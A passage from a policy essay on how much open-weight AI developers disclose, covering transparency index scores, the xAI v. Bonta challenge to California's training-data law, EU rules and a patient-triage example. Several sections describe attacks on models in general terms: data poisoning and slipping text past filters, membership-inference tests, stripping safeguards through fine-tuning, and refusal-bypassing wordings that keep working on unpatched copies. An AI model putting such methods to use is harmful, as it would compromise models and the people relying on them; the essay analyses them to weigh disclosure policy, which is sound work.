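| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% |

Open-weight developers averaged 50 and closed ones about 35, but companies that released weights were not consistently more forthcoming. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models were far more prominent, averaged 30. Without Writer, which sells to businesses, the closed developers also averaged 30. On this evidence, someone who downloads a model from DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba learns about as much about how it was made as a customer of a typical closed developer does.

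Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they used the reports to publish new information. Not submitting a report may have lowered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores. Meta did submit one, so this does not explain its result. Meta had scored 60 the year before, and it published no technical report for Llama 4.

Disclosure can also help a company sell its products. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want to know about the model they are building on because they take on some of its risks. IBM uses this argument to advertise its openness about training. The explanation is plausible, but Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

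### Four reasons for saying nothing

Developers give, or might have, four reasons for withholding information: commercial advantage, security, exposure to copyright claims, and privacy. They often cite these without distinguishing between them. Anthropic used one sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property to explain its silence on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gives different reasons for different items in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which makes its answers more useful.

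Google withholds the cost of its Gemini 2.5 model because the figure could reveal its research investments and product plans to competitors. It also withholds the amount of computation used in training because that figure, combined with others, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

The arithmetic supports Google on this point. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so

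*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the total computation, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed both its 1.2 trillion tokens and a training total of 6 × 10²³ operations. Dividing the second figure by six times the first gives about 83 billion weights, assuming the model used all its weights on every token.

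An open-weight developer has already published *N*, so disclosing either of the other two numbers reveals both. Rivals can also run and study its model. But they can't learn from the numbers which data to collect, how to filter it or which experiments failed, and a company that gives its models away may depend on this knowledge more than one that sells access to them. Releasing weights therefore weakens the commercial case for hiding a model's size and design, but may strengthen the case for hiding its data and training methods.

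Google declines to name its main public datasets because detailed reporting could help attackers with data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading or malicious text where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping that a future model will learn from it. A list of the websites a developer collects from would show the attacker where to put the text. An account of the developer's filters would help the attacker even more, by showing how to get the text past them.

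This danger is much the same whether or not the developer releases its weights, because an attacker can only poison the data of models that have yet to be trained. It also applies to some kinds of information far more than others. Knowing that 80% of a model's data is in English helps an attacker very little. When the Index team asked Google for the size and language mix of its data, Google replied that it does not disclose them and gave no security reason.

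Google's other security concern is that details of a model's size, design and computation could expose weaknesses through reverse engineering. Attackers can already study an open-weight model directly, so withholding a description of its design protects very little.

Closed developers also worry about theft of their weights. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their measures against theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think a company can disclose this much with little or no harm to security. A developer that has published a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft, though it may have other models that it has not released.

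**Exposure to copyright claims.** Wan and colleagues argue that lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing training data, since a list of sources can become evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Google's stated reasons for secrecy do not include copyright, but a company has little to gain from admitting such a motive, so the argument infers it from companies' incentives. The argument also does not explain why IBM, which is subject to the same copyright law, answered every question about its data.

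Wanting to avoid a lawsuit does not make information a trade secret. The law on training is also unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked in June 2026 to appeal a ruling that Meta's training on their books was fair use, and pointed out that judges had already disagreed on the question.

Open weights leave a developer more exposed, because an author can search the model for memorised passages without using a service that filters its answers. But a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce it, so an author who finds nothing still does not know whether the developer used the book. The developer's records could settle this, and a court can order the developer to hand them over. Even then, the answer may be incomplete. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a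 hearing about magazines that Meta had used for training. Meta had named nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge doubted that there were only nine.

Training data contains names, addresses and private messages that people posted or that leaked onto the internet. Publishing the data would spread them further. This privacy risk is a good reason to withhold the records, but a much weaker reason to withhold a description of them, because a developer can state that its data includes personal information without revealing any.

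Google also mentions attacks on privacy. In one common attack, someone who suspects that a model was trained on a document checks whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Anyone with the weights can calculate that probability exactly and as often as they like, whereas a closed service may return only the model's answers. Publishing the weights therefore makes the attack easier even if the developer discloses nothing about the data, though a list of sources would help the attacker choose which documents to test.

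A company can report how people use its model without publishing their private messages, as Anthropic did when it published findings from a million conversations with Claude. Yet none of the 13 companies gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model.

### *xAI v. Bonta*: can a state make developers disclose?

California has tested how much of this silence the law protects. Its statute AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to systems that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if the developer released them in 2022 or later. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), lists twelve things the summary must cover:

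1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
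8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use. It has no general exemption for open-weight models, and it also covers people who substantially modify a system, for instance by fine-tuning it. Loring (2026) points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the law does not require developers to publish weights, architecture or the full contents of their datasets. It is therefore mostly about information that an open-weight developer can still keep secret. A developer must state that it cleaned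 the data and why, but does not have to publish its filtering rules.

The law leaves open how detailed the summary must be. An earlier draft called for a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary" because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. But the final text has no exemption for trade secrets and no provision for redacting them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

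xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. xAI had published the weights of an early model, Grok-1, in 2024 without the training data, so the company had already separated the two in practice. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. Developers spend heavily on finding data their rivals lack, the company argued, and a public summary would give those rivals "a roadmap". It added that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data.

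In its motion, xAI made three constitutional claims. It argued that forcing it to publish a trade secret takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels it to speak, and that the First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship. Finally, it argued that the law is too vague for developers to tell which datasets it covers or how much detail it requires.

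xAI's property claim has support in earlier cases. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data that a company had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress had withdrawn the promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI also cites, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made public the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. AB 2013 also covers models released before it was enacted. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that this could strengthen xAI's claim, since the company could not have expected the disclosure duty when it built those models. The same reasoning helps xAI less with models it began after September 2024.

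But xAI first has to show that the law would make it reveal a trade secret, and it failed to do so. Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to Loring, but found xAI's account of its own datasets too abstract. The company had not shown how they differed from its competitors' datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can file such evidence under seal, so it need not publish a trade secret to prove that it has one.

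The outcome of the First Amendment claim depended on how strictly the court would examine the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and which few laws survive. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

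Bernal's decision to uphold the law was not final. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, which falls short of the likelihood required for an injunction at this stage. xAI has since told the appeals court that Bernal found California's only stated interest, "consumer curiosity", insufficient to justify the law, then speculated that the state might find a better one later (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026).

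Other developers' conduct has hurt xAI's case. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts documents as general as theirs, xAI will struggle to show that compliance must expose anything valuable. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI also posted a summary, which is equally broad. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing might find a source and a range of dates to check, but no list of works.

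California's defence thus has a drawback, since a more general summary poses less risk to trade secrets but also gives the illustrator less information. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is possible for an unusual source, such as an archive that nobody else has thought to license, but hard to believe of a statement that a model learned from the public internet.

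The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. California's lawyers argued that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions, which help people compare systems and trace their biases. They also said that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and developers must comply in the meantime.

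Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, might undo other laws that make AI developers publish information. The court could also require disclosure of some of the twelve items and block it for others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in another November case, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

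## The argument that repurposing favours disclosure

Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about California's law, developers remain free to publish more than any law requires. The argument that they should do so when a model's weights are public has four premises:

1. Releasing the weights moves control of a model from the original developer to whoever holds a copy.
2. The people who now control the model, or who must guard against it, need facts that only the original developer has.
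3. They would act on those facts.
4. What they gain outweighs what the developer loses commercially.

The argument may support disclosing a list of known faults but not the training code, because a premise can be true of one item of information and false of another.

### Control passes to whoever holds a copy

The developer of a closed model knows the most about it and controls it. When OpenAI learned that GPT-4o was encouraging self-harm, it brought back the earlier version, and users did not have to do anything. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could not replace the copies other people run, so its knowledge would help only once those people had it.

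Many developers build on openly available models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. An open-weight model often passes through several developers in different countries. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour, and that it is then hard to establish who is accountable.

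One objection is that people repurpose closed models too. Kriminal.ai resold access to Grok, and researchers have stripped safeguards from closed models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Ordinary businesses also build products on closed models, and often know less about them than they would about an open-weight model. If repurposing is a reason to disclose, it applies to developers of closed models as well.

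This is correct, but it extends the argument to closed models without weakening it for open ones. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer or fix the model for everyone, so it can provide some of the benefits of disclosure without disclosing. Other people have a greater need to know about a fault when the developer can do less about it after release.

### What the weights cannot show

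A more serious objection to the second premise is that anyone with the weights can examine the model directly. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models, and found 258 that used the models in ways that required the weights. They sorted researchers' uses of models into eight types. Five are impossible without the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two more, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings, mostly require them. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and read the answers.

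Researchers did all this work even though the developers had generally withheld their training code and a full account of their data. Outsiders can also reconstruct some of what is missing, as Morris and colleagues did when they found substitutes for fine-tuning data. *WARP* estimated the mix of data used in fine-tuning, with an average error at best of about 5 percentage points for BERT, an early language model, and 10 for GPT-2.

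But training discards information. A model that stored only the average of its data would hold the number 3 after training on either 2 and 4 or 1 and 5, so nobody could work back from the 3 to the right pair. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) uses a similarly simple model to show that no method can recover the exact data when different datasets produce the same trained model. Language models keep far more than an average, including whole memorised passages, so outsiders can recover more from them, though not the complete record.

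One particularly hard fact to recover is whether the training data included the questions in a public test. A model trained on the questions may score well because it has memorised the answers. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases for this and other facts, using 24 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators. Of the 41, 27 were open-weight, and the other 14 also came with substantial access to training code and data. None met the indicator on overlap between training data and tests. Only two gave the mix of languages in enough detail, and only three gave the mix of subjects in enough detail. The open-weight releases met an average of 5.2 of the 24 indicators.

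A developer that reported overlap for only some of its tests received no credit, so a zero does not always mean the developer reported nothing about overlap. ChatGPT reviewed the documents first, and both researchers then checked every score.

Developers also sometimes disclose less about a new model than they did about its predecessor. Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with their predecessors and found that the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the share it drew from each, but its later reports gave only broader descriptions. Someone who adapts a newer model using the older report may be relying on facts that no longer apply.

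The second premise is too strong for safety tests, because anyone with enough skill and hardware can run their own. The reason for the original developer to publish its results is to save money, since a thousand firms might otherwise each pay to repeat the same test.

### What each recipient needs

The third premise is about people who adapt models in good faith and people who protect others from malicious users. Disclosure is not a safeguard against deliberate misuse, because malicious users ignore documentation. Someone who trains an image model to reproduce the likeness of an abuse victim, for example, has no interest in the model's recommended uses.

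| Recipient | What they need from the original developer | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream developers | The make-up of the training data, known faults, training settings, and any earlier models it was built from | Choose a suitable model and decide what to retest |
| Hosting platforms | The model's ancestry and its behaviour in safety tests | Recognise altered copies and find every version that inherits a fault |
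| Independent testers | Test methods and settings, overlap between tests and training data, checkpoints | Check the developer's results and look for causes |
| Defenders, such as security teams | What the model can do for an attacker, and when its weights will be public | Repair the weaknesses it could exploit, if possible before release |
| People harmed | Whether the training data included their work, images or records, and where to report harm | Complain, seek a correction or sue |

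The evidence that recipients would act on disclosed information is strongest for downstream developers. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) sorts the difficulties developers reported when building on released models. Sixty-one were questions about how to do something, 26 concerned missing or inaccurate documentation, and 18 were requests for other material, such as the original training settings and scripts.

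Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 people who reuse models from Hugging Face and 50 who publish them there. Among the reusers, 42% listed performance below the developer's claims as one of their three main worries, and 32% listed incomplete or unclear documentation. When information is missing, reusers search other websites, run small experiments, or switch to a better-documented model. One avoids putting a model into anything like production while important facts are missing. These answers support the third premise, though only about 5% of invited reusers took part, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to reply.

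People who repurpose a model often find little help in its documentation on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, and three-quarters of the cards had something specific about safety. But the safety sections were often just general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented. The researchers measured documentation largely by counting keywords, which shows whether a card mentions a subject but not whether the information is useful.

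Chae and colleagues also describe a problem of hidden heritage. Many developers train their models partly on the output of other models and rarely report this in a standard way. A downstream developer then cannot tell whether a model's refusals come from the original developer's safety work or from imitating another company's model.

Casper and colleagues note that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break their rules, and that using weights alone to work out how all the models on such a platform are related would take millions of comparisons. Most of these comparisons would be unnecessary if each model came with a reliable statement of its parent, the model it was adapted from. However, the original developer can document only the first model in a chain of adaptations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that a parent model's card is on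 average about twice as long as the card of a model adapted from it, and that about 30% of the adapted models' cards contain phrases such as "automatically generated".

**Independent testers.** Casper and colleagues read the reports on ten of the most-downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six of the reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only the one for gpt-oss included results from tests in which the developer deliberately tampered with the model.

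Developers have an incentive to report selectively, and a long safety report can make a model look safer than it is. Chae and colleagues accept this objection and propose outside audits as a partial remedy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar approach "trust but verify" and recommends legal protection for outside testers, a protection that some open-weight developers do not consistently offer. Disclosure in turn helps testers, because a published result gives them a specific claim to check.

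A security team needs to know early what a new model can do. If it learns that the model is good at exploiting a certain kind of browser flaw, it can fix that flaw in its own software, but the warning is much less useful once attackers have the weights. Z.ai's decision to give selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 fits this reasoning.

When a model is open-weight, the people harmed by its use gain the least from the original developer. Someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself online wants to know who made it and with which model, but the developer has no logs to check. It can, however, say whether her photographs were in its training data. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harms after a model's release, so that people who have been harmed can inform developers and regulators.

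### Who can use what developers publish

Even when developers publish information, the people affected may not see or understand it. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 people who work in or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information or protection, including source citations, facts about training data, independent audits and ways to seek redress. They also reported whether the AI tool they had used most recently, or used regularly, offered each one.

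The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. All three groups gave similar importance ratings, so the difference came mainly from what they thought was available. 28% of users felt current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. Information about training data was among the largest gaps in every group.

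These gaps measure perceptions. A user who has never looked for a privacy policy may report that there isn't one, and subtracting a percentage from a converted rating gives only a rough measure of need. The survey also covered generative AI in general, so it does not show whether the gaps are larger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The survey's findings on documentation bear on the third premise, since only 32% of users had heard of or used model cards, compared with 76% of builders. Critics of compulsory disclosure have long argued that nutrition labels and privacy notices impose costs without informing many people. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, who can use them. The survey supports both sides, because a model card is a reasonable way to reach downstream developers but a poor way to reach patients or job applicants, who would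 have to rely on someone else to read it and act.

### What EU rules give a downstream firm

The European Union's AI Act gives downstream firms some right to information, but less than they may need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines a firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's model. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and makes the firm responsible for showing that its tool meets the rules. The researchers turned those rules into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions. One question is whether the firm can see how the whole system computes its scores, including the parts that depend on the other company's model.

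Open weights help the firm with some of the answers. It can analyse which parts of a CV influenced a score, or rerun its tests after the model changes. Other answers depend on the original developer. Under the Act, the fuller documentation, which explains how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices, is only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Downstream firms are entitled to a shorter, more general set of facts, and the developer can withhold some details as trade secrets.

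A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that most of the gap remains. Under the Act, the two companies are also meant to settle what the firm needs in a written agreement. The Act encourages the AI Office to draft model terms for such agreements, but the office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Their analysis rests on the legal texts and one hypothetical system, and they have not yet tried the checklist on a real one. The analysis therefore shows what a firm may be unable to demand, but it doesn't measure how often developers refuse to help.

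Firms that use open-weight models may have an even weaker claim to information. Chae and colleagues explain that the duty to inform downstream firms generally does not cover models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b used about half that, and the model has a permissive licence, so the exemption appears to cover it. A firm that downloads the weights also has no negotiated contract in which to ask for more information.

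### A worked example: patient triage

Suppose a firm with eight employees wants to build a tool that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need care. A nurse makes the final decision. The firm has 40,000 past cases from three clinics. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on half of them and keeps the other half for testing.

The firm can measure a good deal itself:

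- how often the tool rates an urgent case too low
- whether it does worse for patients of a particular age, sex or language
- whether small changes of wording change its answer
- whether fine-tuning has weakened the original safeguards

Other facts have to come from the original developer.

| Fact | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data included the medical exam used for the model's published score | The firm chooses a model that memorised the answers over a better one |
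| How much medical text the model learned from, in which languages and from which years | The tool repeats withdrawn advice, or misreads symptoms described in a language it barely learned |
| Which subjects the developer filtered out | A filter aimed at biological weapons may also have removed material on infections, and the firm does not think to check |
| Which other models' output it learned from | The firm uses a related model as a second opinion, and both make the same mistake |
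| Whether the data included patient records | The tool reveals private details that the firm never knew were there |
| Faults the developer discovered after release | Nurses keep using a version that the developer knows is faulty |

The first row can be put in numbers. Let *c* be the share of exam questions the model has already seen, and suppose it gets all of those right. Let *a* be its accuracy on questions that are new to it. Its score is then

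*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If the model scored 85% and had seen 40% of the questions, its accuracy on new ones is only 75%. A rival that scored 80% without having seen any would be the better choice, but the firm sees only the two scores. It could discover the difference by testing both models on its own private cases, which neither has seen. The firm would then lose some time because it lacked this information, but no patient would be harmed.

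Rare conditions are more dangerous because the firm has few cases to test on. If a condition affects one patient in 2,000, the 20,000 test cases will include about ten patients who have it. If the tool misses 20% of patients with the condition, there is still about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it misses none of those ten, and the firm would see no sign of the problem. If the original developer disclosed that its data contained very little on that branch of medicine, the firm still wouldn't know the tool's miss rate, but it would know to collect more cases in that area before the tool reached a clinic.

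Disclosure by the developer cannot replace the firm's own tests, which matter more. The developer never tested its model on triage, and even the best account of the training data would not show how often the finished tool puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue.

The nurse and the patients need something shorter. Smith and colleagues asked users which three features would help them most in different situations. For a low-stakes task, only 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, but 44% chose it for a question about health. The triage firm has to write that statement itself, and what the firm knows about the model limits how good the statement can be.

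### Free-riding and the risk that developers stop releasing weights

The fourth premise concerns gains and losses that fall on different people. Let *G* be the total gain to everyone who uses a disclosure, *k* the fraction of it that returns to the developer (through customers' trust, for example), and *L* the developer's commercial loss from disclosing. Counting only these gains and losses, disclosure is worthwhile if *G* > *L*, but the developer has a commercial reason to disclose only if *kG* > *L*. When *L* is between *kG* and *G*, the developer will tend to stay silent even though disclosure would be worthwhile overall. This is the usual economic argument for a legal duty to disclose.

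A duty to disclose can backfire, however. Let *R* be what the developer gains from releasing the weights. If *L* is greater than *R* + *kG*, the developer does better by keeping its next model closed, and downstream developers lose both the model and the information. Meta has moved from open to closed release. It made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. But Meta was disclosing little about its models by then, so its decision is no evidence that disclosure duties drive developers away from open release.

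Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights, and a modest duty to disclose would leave those reasons intact. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes open release as a market strategy that leading firms use to shape how other companies build on their technology while they compete for leadership. If the strategy is very valuable, *R* is large, and the burden of publishing known faults is unlikely to outweigh it. The duty might deter a small developer with little to gain from an open release.

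Another objection is that rivals free-ride on what a developer discloses. Xu and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model in which one developer licenses an AI model to a firm that adapts it, and a competing developer arrives later. Information the first developer publishes makes its own AI model cheaper to adapt, but also makes it cheaper for the firm to switch to the competitor. The firm also gains experience with the first AI model, which gives it a reason to stay.

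When that experience matters a lot, the first developer does best by charging a low fee, so that the firm uses the model heavily and learns it well, and by withholding some information. A law requiring full openness could make the competitor so attractive that the first developer gave up on keeping the customer. It would then raise its fee while it still had the customer, and the firm might do less with the model than it would have without the law. If this early loss exceeds the later benefit of easier switching, society is worse off. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". Outside the conditions that produce it, the requirement does no harm or helps, and the trap can disappear if the firm's experience carries over to the competitor's model.

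The result is a reason to be cautious about sweeping mandates, but it applies less to the facts the triage firm needs, because full openness in this model is an extreme case that includes tools and usage rights as well as information. The damage also comes through a higher fee, but many developers charge nothing for downloaded weights, although they may charge for running the AI model as a service.

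Competition seems to be a minor reason why people who publish models on Hugging Face leave them incompletely documented. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, about 64% said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model completely, while 13% said this of competitive concerns. Most respondents release only a few models a year, so their answers are a poor guide to companies like Meta or OpenAI. For smaller developers, *L* is mostly working hours, and requiring only a short list of facts would keep it low.

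Nobody has measured *G* or *L*, so the fourth premise has to be judged separately for each item. Known faults, overlap with public tests, the rough mix of languages and subjects, and the names of parent models are useful to many downstream developers and would do little to help a rival build a competing product. The exact selection of training data and the training code would help a rival much more, and few downstream developers could afford to retrain a model with them. The argument is therefore strong for the first group and weak for the second. The only cost it includes is the developer's commercial loss, but attackers as well as security teams can read a published list of faults.

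## The argument that repurposing favours withholding

A list of a model's faults can help an attacker choose a method just as it helps a downstream developer choose what to retest. The argument for withholding such information once the weights are public has four premises:

1. Information about a model helps an attacker more when the attacker already holds the weights.
2. Defenders gain less from it, because nobody can patch the copies in circulation.
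3. Attackers would not soon get the information some other way.
4. Withholding would in fact keep it from them.

The premises are about publication to everyone, and only about its effect on security. A disclosure that makes misuse slightly worse may still be worthwhile if it helps science or people the model has harmed.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most systematic treatment of the question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether publishing research raises or lowers the harm from people who deliberately misuse it. By "disclosure" they mean releasing code and weights as well as publishing findings.

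Two factors determine how much attackers gain. One is counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would have the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that a rival group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse its own publication. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

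The other factor is whether attackers can use published research. This depends on whether they follow and understand it, and on how much else they need, such as money, equipment or practical skill. It also depends on how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, attackers can learn from a detector's design how to evade it.

Both factors apply to defenders too. A publication may give them an idea they would not have had, or it may alert them to a danger they had overlooked, and it does neither if they already knew. Their gain also depends on three further things:

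- **Effort.** How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
- **Availability of a solution.** Can a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it built into the system? Can defenders detect the attack, and is detecting it enough? Some attacks overwhelm any defence.
- **Spread of the solution.** A company can change its website in one place. Other solutions require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

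Attackers with very little skill cannot use a publication, and the most skilled would have worked it out themselves. Those who gain most are between the two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. The size of this zone depends on what the publication contains. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have had the insight, the zone includes nearly everyone else who can apply it. If the publication includes a finished program for exploiting a software flaw, the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill.

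Different parts of a publication can therefore help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to skilled attackers who had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled attackers, since experts could rewrite it from the description. Weights matter most to people who could not afford to train the model. Released weights also let these people use information that would otherwise be useless to them, such as a good fine-tuning recipe.

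### Why the norms of software security may not fit AI

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and the public later, once the maker has had time to fix it. This practice is called "responsible disclosure", a term OpenAI used when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019. OpenAI's critics also drew on information security to argue for faster publication. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, compared language models to information security tools, which researchers need to expose misuse and guard against it.

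Shevlane and Dafoe think openness often works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret does little to protect users.

Those facts do not hold everywhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Disclosure favours attackers even more with nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone design a better shelter.

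Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the master key more than the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People identify each other by voice, and no update can remove that habit, which is useful nearly all the time. A system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, though they do not estimate the fraction.

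Their examples come from a time when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. Hacking has since become a central concern, and the older norms from software security fit it better. If GLM-5.3 can exploit a known browser flaw, the browser's maker can fix the flaw and send the fix to every user. Their doubts about borrowing those norms remain strong for weaknesses in the AI model itself and for attacks on people's trust.

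### What the weights add to the value of information

Someone who has a model's weights and learns of a weakness in it can exploit that weakness in private and as often as necessary, whereas a customer of a closed model has to go through the developer's servers, where the developer may notice. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons to expect openness to favour attackers as models improve. Besides retraining an open model, attackers can study it to find weaknesses they would not easily have discovered otherwise. Seger and colleagues were writing about whether to release a model at all, and they thought open release had so far done more good than harm. But their reasoning also supports caution about what a developer publishes after the weights, because fine-tuning instructions are much more useful to people who have a model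 to fine-tune.

However, an attacker with the weights may not need the information, because they can experiment instead. Hossain and colleagues used trial and error, without inside knowledge from the developers, to get harmful answers from every model they tested. A description of how a developer trained its model to refuse would have saved them little effort.

Public weights can even make some information less dangerous. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) warn that details of a model's training methods, size or capabilities could help malicious people build a similar one. This is a good reason for the developer of a closed model to be careful, but a criminal who can download a model does not need to rebuild it. The details might still help a well-funded group train a stronger successor, though far fewer people can do that than can fine-tune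 an existing model.

The premise is most convincing for knowledge that takes a lot of experimentation to find. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes, its staff presumably learned which examples and settings worked and which did not. Publishing that record would spare a less skilled team the failed attempts. Data-filtering rules are similarly useful because they show which material the developer removed, and someone with the weights can try to train it back in. Both kinds of information fit the Goldilocks zone, since a professional team could use them but might not produce them.

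### Copies nobody can patch

If somebody publishes a wording that gets past an open-weight model's refusals, the wording will keep working on old copies even after the developer releases a correction. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution may exist but not spread, and Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have a reason to refuse the correction.

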